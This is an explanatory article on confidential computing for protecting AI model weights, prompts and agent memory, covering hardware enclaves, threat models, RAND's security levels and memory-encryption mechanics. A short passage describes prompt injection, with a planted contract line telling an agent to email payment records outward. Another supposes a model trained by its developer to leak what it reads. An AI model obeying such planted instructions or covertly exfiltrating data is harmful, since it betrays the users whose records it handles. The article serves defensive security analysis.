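# Encrypting AI model weights and agent memory while they are being processed

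## What is data in use, and why do the usual kinds of encryption leave it exposed?

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that keep a running program's memory unreadable to whoever operates the machine. It protects data that ordinary encryption leaves exposed. Companies routinely encrypt the data they store and send, but a processor needs data in readable form to work on it, and on a rented server the memory that holds this readable copy belongs to somebody else. In AI, the exposed data includes a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced and often their owner's most valuable property. It also includes everything an AI agent collects during a task. An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls outside tools.

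### Three states of data

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, sorts data into three states in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), and its terms for them are now the common ones. Data at rest is in storage, on a disk or in a backup. Data in transit is crossing a network. Data in use is whatever a program is currently working on. It is held in the machine's main memory, in the small, fast caches beside the processor's cores, and in the registers, which hold the values used in arithmetic.

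The encryption used for stored and travelling data is mostly symmetric, meaning that the same secret key turns readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) and back. Disk encryption applies a symmetric cipher, usually AES, to every block it writes. With TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, the two ends first agree on a key and then use it to encrypt every message. Both uses are common. Microsoft, for example, says its Azure cloud already encrypts data at rest and in transit.

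Disk encryption and TLS don't protect data while a program is processing it. The operating system decrypts each block as it reads it from the disk, and the server decrypts each message as it arrives, because the program can do nothing useful with ciphertext. AES output looks random by design, so anyone who multiplies two encrypted numbers and decrypts the product gets noise. (Some special schemes do allow arithmetic on ciphertext, but they require far more computation.) A thief who copies the memory of the running machine can therefore read everything in it, even though stealing the disk or recording the network traffic would reveal nothing.

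Vendors often make this point, but *Confidential computing*, a note from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), also describes the risk that unauthorised people may read or change data while a cloud service processes it in clear text. Criminals have already exploited this weakness. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) cites the breach at the US retailer Target, where malware scraped data from memory.

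### Who can read the memory of a rented server

Cloud customers often rent only a share of a physical machine, in the form of a virtual machine. This is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system and what appears to be its own memory. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines, divides the hardware among them, and maintains the tables that map each one's memory to places in the physical chips. The operator, usually the cloud provider, controls the hypervisor, and anyone who controls those tables can read any virtual machine's memory.

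AMD (2016) wrote in the slides introducing its memory encryption: "Hypervisor has full access to guest secrets in memory." This describes how virtualisation works, though AMD had a product to sell. AMD also described two threats: an administrator who scrapes a customer's data out of memory, and a hypervisor bug that lets one customer steal from another. The 2015 VENOM flaw in QEMU, a widely used virtualisation program, was a recent example of such a bug.

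Operators can copy a virtual machine's memory without breaking in. They do it routinely when they save a snapshot of a machine or move it to other hardware while it runs. Encrypting the disk from inside the virtual machine gives a customer little protection against them, because the disk key sits in the same memory. So the customer has to trust the operator's staff, along with everything the Confidential Computing Consortium lists: the hardware, the firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the software that manages the whole fleet.

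### One request, step by step

Suppose a company has adapted a 70-billion-parameter model to its own contracts and runs it as an agent on a rented virtual machine with several GPUs. An employee asks the agent to check a supplier's invoice.

The weights are loaded before any user sends a request. They are stored encrypted on disk, and at start-up the serving program fetches the key, reads the file and decrypts it into host memory, the main memory attached to the CPU. In the usual 16-bit format each weight takes 2 bytes, so 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. From host memory they travel over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and devices such as GPUs, into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU chip. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 80 GB of HBM, so the company running the model has to split it over at least two GPUs, which pass intermediate results to each other over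 NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection.

An operator could take the model at several points. The disk key is in host memory, and the whole model at least passes through there. The model's 140 GB then crosses PCIe in readable form and stays in HBM for as long as the service runs. Without special protection, the hypervisor can reach it there too. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that during ordinary inference, weights, prompts and generated text are all plaintext in host memory and on the links between the chips. Both work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, but their description is uncontroversial.

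Next, the employee's question arrives over TLS. The serving program decrypts it, and from then on it is ordinary text in host memory. The program parses the request, wraps it in a template and splits it into tokens, the word fragments a language model operates on. Any of these stages can leave another copy behind, and an operator needs only one copy to read the question. A prompt is also only a few kilobytes, whereas copying 140 GB of weights out of a data centre takes time and might set off an alarm.

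On the GPU the question turns into something much larger. At every layer the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value, which it consults when it processes later tokens. It stores them so as not to compute them again, and this store is the KV cache. Its size follows from the shape of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a widely used open model family, gives the 70-billion-parameter version 80 layers and 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer). The model's width of 8,192, divided among 64 attention heads, leaves 128 numbers per head. With 2 bytes per number, the formula in Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, comes out as

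2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token.

The cache for a long context of 131,072 tokens then takes up exactly 40 GiB (42.9 GB). *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) calculates that the cache in this case is about 31% of the size of the weights. Together, the cache and weights take up 183 GB, more than two H100s can hold. The text itself is perhaps half a megabyte, at the usual rate of about four characters of English per token.

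Newer designs store less. *Minima-KV* (2026) calculates 65,536 bytes per token for Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model in which only 16 of the 64 layers keep this kind of cache. That comes to 8 GiB for a context of the same length. The saving makes little difference to confidentiality, because the cached numbers still derive from the words in the context. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) lists reconstruction attacks on cached model state among the known threats to users' privacy.

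A chatbot would answer at this point, but the agent still has to retrieve the supplier's contract from a document store and log in to the accounting system to look up past payments. The login requires a password or an access token, which has to be in memory in usable form when the agent presents it. The contract and payment records arrive over TLS, the serving machine decrypts them, and the agent adds them to its context, so the KV cache grows again. Of everything an operator could copy during this sequence, the access token may do the most damage for its size, because it gives access to a system outside the rented server.

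### What counts as an agent's memory

All of this accumulated material is the agent's memory. It consists of the context the agent is working from, the KV cache computed from that context, retrieved documents, tool results, credentials, and any records kept from one task to the next. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey from Imperial College London, divides agent memory into a short-term tier, which is the active context, and longer-term tiers, which hold searchable document stores and records of past interactions. The boundaries between tiers are not firm, and *KV-LTM* (2026) treats saved KV caches as an assistant's long-term memory.

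Forough and colleagues also count the weights as memory, which they call "parametric memory". For questions of secrecy, it is better to treat the weights separately, because they belong to the model's owner and are the same for every user, whereas the rest of the memory belongs to the user or the user's employer and changes with every step. The two owners may well be different companies, each with reason to keep its data from both the other and the operator. The survey does show that an agent, unlike a single call to a model, gathers sensitive context across sessions, with no obvious point at which anyone clears it.

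The data stays in memory even after a request ends. Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much remains in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. They put a random marker into each prompt, searched the program's memory after the reply, and found 13 or 14 readable copies of every prompt. After twelve users had used the program in succession, the researchers could still recover prompts from eleven of them, with 110 copies in all.

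The copies came from ordinary memory handling rather than a particular mistake. Text buffers move when they grow and leave the old version behind, short-lived objects hold further copies, and the memory manager reclaims freed space without wiping it. The researchers wrote a patch that wiped some of the buffers, which reduced the count to 78 copies, but these still covered eleven of the twelve users. They tested a consumer program, not a cloud service, so the numbers may differ there. But the causes are common to a lot of software, and a hypervisor can search a virtual machine's memory at least as thoroughly as the researchers searched the program's.

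### Why not decrypt only at the moment of use?

A program can keep its data encrypted in memory, decrypt each piece just before the processor needs it, and wipe it afterwards. This is sensible for a password used once an hour, but a language model uses nearly all of its data nearly all of the time. As Singh explains, generating each new token requires a full pass through the model and reading the entire KV cache.

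Asad and Grunseid put the maximum AES speed of one CPU core at about 13.9 GB per second. At that rate, decrypting 140 GB of weights takes about ten seconds, and they would have to be decrypted again for every token the model generates (or for every batch of tokens, when it serves many users at once). More cores would shorten the wait, but the program would still have to keep the key in memory, where the operator could copy it and use it to decrypt the rest of the weights.

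So the key has to be kept where the operator's software cannot read it, which in practice means inside the processor, and the hardware has to block that software's access.

### Confidential computing and its short history

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an isolated area meant to prevent outsiders, including the operator, from reading the data or altering the data or code. "Attested" means that the hardware can issue a signed statement of what is running there, which a remote customer can check before sending anything secret. Most products encrypt the data, but the definition doesn't require it, because hardware can also protect data by blocking access to it. The phrase "encrypted in use", common in marketing, can therefore refer to data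 that is unencrypted but that the hardware stops outsiders from accessing.

Intel brought the idea to its mainstream processors in 2015 with SGX, which isolates part of a single program. Developers had to decide which part to put inside, and the limits on its memory constrained large workloads. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), presented in 2016, protects a whole virtual machine instead, so existing software could run unchanged. Each virtual machine has its own AES key, and a hypervisor reading its memory finds only ciphertext. In 2017 AMD extended the encryption to the contents of the processor's registers, and a later version, SEV-SNP, added protection against tampering. Intel's own design for whole virtual machines, TDX, reached selected cloud providers in 2023. Virtual machines of this type, now called confidential virtual machines, can have terabytes of memory (*OTRO*, 2026),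 which is ample for a large model. But the protection covered only the CPU side of the machine, and large models run on GPUs. The first GPU with confidential computing was NVIDIA's H100. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) documented the early-access release in July 2023, and NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates general access to April 2024. NVIDIA has since added the feature to its next generation, Blackwell.

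## Whom does confidential computing keep out, and whom does it not?

Confidential computing is meant to keep out whoever runs the machine and anyone who has broken into the operator's software. It doesn't protect data on a stolen disk or a tapped network cable, so companies still need ordinary encryption too. The table shows whether each kind of protection, used alone, stops a given attacker from reading the data.

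| Attacker | Encryption at rest | Encryption in transit | Protection in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen disk | Yes, if the key is somewhere else | No | No, it covers memory and not files |
| Eavesdropper on the network | No | Yes | No, messages still need TLS |
| Another customer on the same machine | No, the data is in memory | No | Yes |
| Malicious administrator | No, the disk key is in memory | No, the server decrypts messages on arrival | Yes, but the administrator can still switch the machine off |
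| Compromised hypervisor or boot firmware | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the customer checks the machine before sending secrets |
| Person with physical access | Only for a disk whose key is out of reach | Only for traffic on the network cable | Partly: the design covers taps on some links, but not opening the chip package |

The right-hand column describes what the designs are meant to do, but the products have not always done it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University of NVIDIA's GPUs, cites many published flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines.

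### The attacker the designers had in mind

A threat model is a list of the powers that designers assume an attacker has. In the one that Gu and colleagues set out for NVIDIA's GPUs, the attacker controls the boot firmware (the code that starts a machine before any operating system loads), the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices. The attacker can also record and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU to another virtual machine, or pull it out of its slot. The design is supposed to keep weights and prompts secret despite all of this.

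Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a service will stay up. An operator can always stop a virtual machine, disconnect its network or cut the power. In NVIDIA's own white paper, *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain that the hypervisor cannot reach the memory keys, which disappear when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. So an operator who cuts off an agent halfway through a task destroys whatever the agent hadn't saved, but shouldn't be able to read it.

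Gu and colleagues also exclude attacks that open the chip package to probe its internal connections or the high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That risk should deter a dishonest technician, but a state intelligence agency could afford to lose a few GPUs.

NVIDIA's white paper similarly distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" physical attacks, and NVIDIA promises protection only against the basic kind. One example is an interposer, a device that an attacker fits into a connection to record the signals passing through. The promise covers both PCIe and the host's memory modules, but NVIDIA relies on CPU makers to encrypt host memory, so protection there depends on their products. Servers also have a management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard that lets technicians control the server remotely.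 NVIDIA says its GPUs block the controller from accessing customer data and let it read only basic health information.

A neighbouring customer is probably the easiest attacker on the list to exclude. NVIDIA's confidential modes assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine, and Gu and colleagues note that most published attacks on GPU hardware assume that attacker and victim share a GPU.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim is to make reading a TEE's contents an economically or logically unattractive way to attack a running program, which is a weaker goal than making theft impossible. By that standard, the same machine could be secure enough for an invoice but not for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

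### Who hides what from whom

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, identifies three parties involved in producing a model's answer: the model owner, the data owner, and the provider of the machines. Each may have reasons to distrust the other two.

"Confidential AI" can therefore mean several arrangements. It matters who controls the code inside the TEE, because that code handles everything in plaintext. The hardware stops the operator from reading the TEE's memory, but it doesn't restrict what the program sends out.

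**A user hides prompts from the operator.** *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute as examples. In services like these, the company that runs the servers generally also decides what software runs on them, including the code that reads the prompts. The user can keep prompts secret from the company only if the user, or somebody the user trusts, can inspect that code and confirm that the servers are running it. Without that check, the user no longer has to trust the company's administrators but still has to trust its programmers.

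**A developer hides weights from the operator.** The developer may want to run its model in a rented data centre, at a small site close to its users, or on a customer's own servers. It normally controls the code and has no motive to leak its own weights, so the main dangers are mistakes and dishonest employees. The weights are hardest to protect on a customer's premises, where the customer is both the operator and the user, and has physical access to the machine for as long as it likes.

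This second arrangement does not necessarily protect users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the user's encrypted connection ends at the provider's ordinary servers, which decrypt the prompt and pass it to the TEE. The weights are well protected, but the provider can read every prompt. A company could truthfully advertise such a service as using confidential computing. The prompts are hidden from the provider only if the encrypted connection runs all the way into the TEE.

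**User and developer hide their assets from each other.** Suppose the company with the invoice agent had licensed its model from a developer, and each wanted to keep something secret from the other: the developer its weights, and the company its contracts. NVIDIA calls this kind of situation a "circular lack of trust", since the owner of the machines isn't trusted either. No single party can safely control the code, because a developer that builds the program could add a function that copies out the contracts, and an operator that builds it could add one that copies out the weights.

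Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose keeping secrets out of the program. The program becomes a generic loader that fetches an encrypted model, decrypts it inside the TEE and runs it. Each party can then read the source code, build the program and check that the result matches what is running.

A user can't determine how an agent will behave by reading the loader's code, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights. The user isn't allowed to see the weights, and auditing them by reading would be almost impossible anyway. This hardly matters for secrecy with a plain chatbot, because its answers go only to the user. But an agent can send messages and call outside tools, so a dishonest developer could in principle train a model to pass on what it reads. To guard against this, the user would have to restrict where the agent can send data as well as check the loader's code.

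### What remains possible with perfect hardware

Even if the chips worked exactly as designed, an attacker could look for bugs in the protected software. There is a lot of it, because a confidential virtual machine contains a whole operating system and an AI service adds large libraries such as PyTorch. The host also carries all traffic in and out of the TEE, so a hostile operator can send malformed replies to the programs inside, hoping that one mishandles them. A single serious bug could let the attacker run code where the weights and prompts are readable. It would also expose the GPU because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the virtual machine has full rights to configure it.

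Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even after a known flaw is fixed, an attacker can start an old version of the program that still has it. If the owner never withdrew that version's permission to receive the decryption key, the old program will obtain the key and the attacker can exploit the flaw.

Prompt injection doesn't require a conventional software bug. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line in the supplier's contract telling the agent to email the payment records to a certain address. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of tokens, and it sometimes follows instructions hidden in the documents. Attestation would not detect this, because it covers the software that was loaded, not the text the model reads afterwards.

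An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Even if the TEE protects the access token for the accounting system from theft, the agent may still use it to pay the wrong invoice. The company has to limit what the token permits, for example by allowing it to read records but not make payments. Once the agent sends a document to an outside tool, the TEE does not protect that copy.

An attacker can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, the attacker signs up as a customer, asks a very large number of questions, and trains another model on the answers. The copy is usually imperfect, but the attacker can make it without breaking into the protected machine. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND treats distillation as a separate route to a model and warns that strong defences on one route don't make up for gaps on another. It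 recommends limiting how much each account can ask and checking for suspicious queries both automatically and manually.

Those checks conflict with hiding prompts from the operator, because staff who can't read prompts can't review the suspicious ones. The service could run an automatic detector inside the TEE, where users could inspect its code, or it could look only at the volume and timing of requests. Either way, it gives up some of the human review that RAND has in mind.

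Finally, confidential computing does not keep out an insider who can approve the software image. If an employee gets code that leaks data into the approved version, attestation will still succeed. Controlling the key can be just as useful to a thief. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, edits the policy that sets who may decrypt the weights, and decrypts them outside the TEE.

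RAND proposes requiring at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this rule. Against stronger attackers, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours to give colleagues time to notice and block a malicious change. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research prototype for private AI services, adds tamper-proof software logs, which should make it harder to hide a bad release.

### What RAND recommends for model weights

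RAND's report defines five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Confidential computing first appears at SL4, which should defeat most standard operations by attackers such as leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred such operations a year.

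The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, who disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 require. But RAND found "overwhelming agreement" that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. It also judged the GPU versions of mid-2024 not yet ready for production, and attached three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks, which RAND said the GPU versions of the time lacked.
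- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored nowhere else, must encrypt the weights.
- The TEE must run only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and this code may output nothing except the model's response.

Many systems keep the key in a cloud provider's key service, which releases it to a machine that passes attestation. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's rule about the key effectively requires a key service inside the TEE itself. They admit that this is hard to build on some current platforms because a protected virtual machine may have nowhere permanent to store the key.

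RAND expects developers to control the building even if they use confidential computing. From SL3 upwards, it wants the weights on machines that the developer shares with no other organisation, and at SL4 it accepts a cloud service only if the developer's hardware has at least a separate room. It also asks for guards, a ban on phones and laptops near the equipment, and four independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail. Confidential computing would be at most one of those layers. Vendors, by contrast, usually argue that it lets customers safely rent space on somebody else's computers.

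Another SL4 measure would limit the damage if a TEE leaked. RAND suggests hardware that limits the total data leaving the protected site each year to a small fraction of the weights' size, perhaps 5%. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. At four characters per token, this allows roughly 400 tokens per second for the whole site, which a busy commercial service would exceed. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical.

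For SL5, RAND wanted a sealed device for AI models, similar to the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use for their most valuable keys, but no such device existed. The weights would exist in usable form only inside it. The device would answer prompts and allow limited further training, and its circuits, not just its software, would prevent it from releasing the weights. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

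Later publications have not removed the condition about physical attacks. NVIDIA's white paper of August 2025, which covers its newer Blackwell GPUs, still puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. NVIDIA says it now defends against an interposer on PCIe, but an intelligence agency with access to the building could try more than that. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a later guide to AI security, is more optimistic. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets for customers, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The page offers no test results to support this, so the 2024 report is the better guide on this point.

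Developers who use several kinds of chip also may not find confidential computing available on all of them. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, surveyed public documentation around the beginning of 2026 and found that, of the processors leading American developers use, only NVIDIA's GPUs had on-chip support. If a developer also serves its model on other chips, a thief, who needs only one copy, can target the less protected one there.

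RAND (2026) extended its framework from weights to the algorithmic insights behind a model. These are harder to contain because an engineer can leave with them in their head, as the 2024 report observed of a model's architecture. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) began to turn the framework's highest level into a standard for data centres, on the view that developers need rules they can update and work with productively.

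RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes furthest, proposing purpose-built SL5 facilities that strictly separate the parts of the system, use data diodes (links that physically carry data in only one direction) and rely on mathematical proofs that critical components behave correctly. RAND now says that such facilities can be built with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

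## How does a processor compute on memory that is encrypted?

The processor decrypts data on its way in, computes on the plaintext, and encrypts the results on their way out. An AES circuit in the memory controller, the part of the chip that exchanges data with main memory, does the encryption and decryption. Intel (2026) describes this arrangement in a technical paper on its processors, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai, describes the same one for AMD's. The memory chips hold ciphertext, while the caches and registers hold readable data, as on any other machine.

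The designers chose this boundary partly because decrypting at every cache access would slow the processor down too much. They also assumed that an attacker might tap the wires outside the chip package but not the circuits inside it. But the hypervisor runs on the same chip as the customer's program, so the processor also needs access rules that keep other software away from the plaintext.

### One write and one read

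Suppose the invoice agent runs in a confidential virtual machine and stores its access token for the accounting system in memory. Caches and main memory exchange data in units of 64 bytes, called cache lines. The write goes like this:

1. The core puts the token into a cache line as plaintext. Nothing has reached the memory chips yet.
2. Later the cache needs the space and passes the line to the memory controller, along with its physical address and a number that identifies the virtual machine. AMD calls this number an ASID. Intel calls it a KeyID and puts it in the top bits of the address.
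3. The memory controller uses the number to find the virtual machine's key in an internal table that software cannot read.
4. The AES engine encrypts the line as four separate blocks of 16 bytes, mixing the address into each one.
5. The ciphertext crosses the memory bus to the memory chips.

When the agent needs to log in, it reads the token back:

1. The core translates the address used by the program into a physical address. This takes two sets of page tables, one inside the virtual machine and one outside it.
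2. The processor checks that the page belongs to this virtual machine. AMD's chips do so at the end of the translation, whereas Intel's TDX relies on trusted page tables and a further check when a line arrives from memory.
3. If a cache still holds the line, the core gets the plaintext at once, with no decryption.
4. Otherwise the memory controller fetches the ciphertext, finds the key as before, decrypts the line and passes it to the cache.
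5. The core loads the token into a register, and the program uses it.

The registers need separate protection because the hypervisor regularly takes over the same core, for example to handle an interrupt. AMD's hardware first saves the virtual machine's registers to memory, encrypted with that machine's key. TDX instead uses the TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machines. The module stores the register contents in protected memory and clears them from the core, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), an IBM study based on public documents and source code.

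### The encryption formula

Each 16-byte block goes through the same calculation. *CipherGuard* (2025), a paper on attacks that exploit this encryption, gives it for AMD's chips in a form equivalent to

C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the plaintext block, C is the ciphertext, and E_K is AES encryption under the virtual machine's key K. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two bit strings and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is the tweak, a value that depends on the block's physical address. To decrypt, the engine reverses the steps by computing P = D_K(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D_K is AES decryption.

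Cryptographers call this construction XEX, for XOR-encrypt-XOR. AMD used it with 128-bit keys in its Milan generation of server chips, and added XTS, a standard built on XEX, with 256-bit keys in the next generation, Genoa. Intel also uses XTS. AMD derives the tweak from the block's address and a random seed set when the machine starts, as *Cipherfix* (2022) describes for SEV. Intel's engine derives it by encrypting the physical address with a second key, the tweak key.

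As a toy example with 4-bit blocks, suppose address A has the tweak 0011, address B has the tweak 1001, and the cipher turns 0110 into 1011, 1100 into 0010, and 0111 into 0001.

| Value written | Address | Value ⊕ tweak | After the cipher | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | A | 0110 | 1011 | 1000 |
| 0101 | B | 1100 | 0010 | 1011 |
| 0101 again | A | 0110 | 1011 | 1000 |
| 0100 | A | 0111 | 0001 | 0010 |

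The same value produces different ciphertext at the two addresses, so an attacker can't find repeated data by comparing memory locations. The attacker also can't usefully move ciphertext. If they copy 1000 from A to B, the virtual machine decrypts it with B's tweak and gets 1110, which is junk.

But writing 0101 to A a second time produces 1000 again, because the key, the address and the value have not changed.

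### What repeated ciphertext reveals

Someone who watches the ciphertext at one address can tell when the value there changes, because the ciphertext changes if and only if the plaintext does (*Zebrafix*, 2025). Suppose the agent keeps a "payment approved" flag in a block whose other bytes stay constant. The observer sees when the flag flips, and when it flips back, because the old ciphertext returns. If the observer learns what one of the two ciphertexts stands for, they can read the flag from then on.

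Intel describes this kind of encryption as a codebook, with a separate codebook for every 16-byte block. The more values a block can take, the more entries an observer has to collect. Long documents and KV caches probably reveal little this way because their blocks vary so much. Flags, counters and other small values are more exposed.

Cryptographic code is exposed too, even when programmers have written it so that its timing reveals nothing. *CipherGuard* describes a routine that swaps two numbers if a bit of the secret key is 1 and leaves them alone if it is 0. If the ciphertext doesn't change, the bit was 0. Researchers have extracted whole keys from SEV-SNP machines this way.

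Software can add random bits to a sensitive block. Intel points out that adding them once only makes the codebook larger, and that the program has to change them at every write, which uses extra storage.

Hardware can also stop other software from seeing the ciphertext. On older AMD chips, the hypervisor could read it. AMD introduced ciphertext hiding, which makes the memory controller withhold the ciphertext, with its Zen 5 processors, according to the company's *SNPeek* bulletin. The operator has to switch the feature on, but a customer can require it for the virtual machine to start. Under TDX, a hypervisor that reads a protected line gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

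Somebody with a probe on the memory bus can still see the ciphertext. Intel says AES-XTS protects secrecy only against attackers who see the ciphertext once, such as a thief who pulls out the memory modules. Intel does not claim that it protects secrecy against an attacker who can watch the ciphertext change.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

So far the subject has been confidentiality, which means that outsiders can't read the data. Integrity means that they can't alter it undetected. Freshness means that a program reading from memory gets the latest data written there, not an old copy.

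Encryption alone does not ensure that data is unaltered (integrity) or current (freshness). Suppose the agent's memory holds a supplier's bank account number, and the agent replaces it after a fraud warning. An attacker who controls the hypervisor could save the old ciphertext before the correction and restore it afterwards. It would decrypt correctly because its address and key are unchanged, and the agent would pay the fraudster. The attacker would need to know roughly where the number was stored, but would not need to read it.

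AMD calls this a replay attack in its 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, and lists three others. The hypervisor can corrupt memory with random bytes. It can remap a page, so that an address the virtual machine already uses points to a different physical page. It can also alias two of the virtual machine's pages to the same physical page, so that a write to one overwrites the other. The first two versions of SEV had no defence against any of these, because AMD had assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but would not be malicious. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. When a virtual machine reads a private page, it must get either the value it last wrote there or an exception.

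### How each design controls page ownership

**AMD SEV-SNP** lets the hypervisor manage the outer page tables but checks the translations they produce. It keeps a Reverse Map Table in main memory, with one entry for each 4 KB physical page. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address where the page should appear in that machine's memory. The hypervisor can change entries only through special instructions, and the processor blocks software from writing to a page it doesn't own. This prevents replay and corruption by software, since both require writing to the victim's memory. The table also prevents aliasing, because each entry holds only one address.

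Preventing remapping takes an extra step. Suppose the hypervisor assigns a new physical page to the agent's virtual machine and changes its page tables so that the address of the bank details leads to that page. When the hypervisor creates the entry, the hardware clears a "validated" mark that only the virtual machine can set. The agent's next read then causes an exception. Asad and colleagues stress that the operating system inside must then stop and not validate the address again. If it did, the hypervisor would have two valid pages for one address and could switch between them.

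The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware, generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it directly into the memory controller. The hypervisor assigns each virtual machine an ASID but never receives the key.

**Intel TDX** gives control of the outer page tables for private memory to the TDX Module instead of the hypervisor. The module runs in a processor mode that other software can enter only through defined calls. The hypervisor still chooses which physical pages to provide, but the module checks them against its own table of page metadata, and the virtual machine must accept each page before using it as main memory. The hypervisor also picks an unused KeyID, and the module has the processor generate a new key for it. Software outside this mode can't use the KeyIDs reserved for TDX.

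TDX also stores an ownership bit with every 64-byte line of memory. The memory controller sets the bit when protected software writes the line and clears it when anything else does. AMD's hardware blocks a hostile write to a whole line, but Intel's lets it through. When the victim next reads the line, Intel's processor returns a fixed pattern and marks the data as poisoned, so the hypervisor can destroy data but cannot substitute its own.

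Customers of either company have to trust its firmware as well as its circuits. Intel publishes the source code of the TDX Module but, as Cheng and colleagues point out, customers still have to trust that the signed version matches the published code.

Intel SGX isolates part of a program in a protected area called an enclave, though some developers put a whole application in one. A protected table records each enclave page's permissions and type. All enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so the key doesn't separate them from each other. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that access controls keep enclaves separate, and that encryption protects only data leaving the chip.

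| | Intel SGX on servers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Part of a program, or one application | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
| Encryption keys | One for all enclaves, inside the processor | One per virtual machine, generated by the processor for the TDX Module | One per virtual machine, generated by the AMD Secure Processor |
| Control of page ownership | The processor, with a protected page table | The TDX Module, plus an ownership bit for each line | The processor, with the Reverse Map Table |
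| What a hypervisor gets if it reads private memory | A fixed value | A fixed pattern | Ciphertext, unless ciphertext hiding is on |

In all three designs, some memory stays unprotected so that programs can communicate with the outside world. A confidential virtual machine marks certain pages as shared, and network cards and other devices read and write those pages. The hypervisor can read them too, so the software has to encrypt sensitive data, for example with TLS, before putting it there.

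Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture uses isolation to keep the hypervisor out of protected memory, and this isolation does not depend on encryption. A table records which of four separate "worlds" owns each page of memory, and the processor enforces those assignments. Only a trusted program called the Monitor can change the table.

AWS Nitro Enclaves also rely on isolation. Amazon's hypervisor gives each enclave separate memory and processor cores, which keeps out other customers and the customer's own administrators. The customer has to trust the hypervisor, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to make that trust unnecessary.

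### The integrity tree of early SGX

Ownership rules stop software attacks, but not someone who attaches a device to the memory bus and changes the stored data directly. Early SGX was designed to withstand that as well. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes how it did so on Intel's desktop chips.

Every protected cache line had its own version counter, which changed at each write. The encryption used the counter together with the address:

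C = P ⊕ E_K(address, version)

Writing the same value twice therefore produced different ciphertext, which removed the codebook problem. The engine also computed a message authentication code (MAC) for each line. A MAC is a short tag calculated with a secret key, so an attacker who changes the data can't work out the matching tag. The MAC also covered the version number, so an old line would fail the check against a newer version.

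The counters, however, were in main memory because the chip had no room for them. An attacker could put back the old line, the old MAC and the old counter together, and all three would match. To prevent this, the engine packed the counters eight to a line and gave each line a MAC that depended on a counter one level up. It grouped and protected those higher counters in the same way. After a few levels, the remaining counters fitted into 4 KB of storage on the chip.

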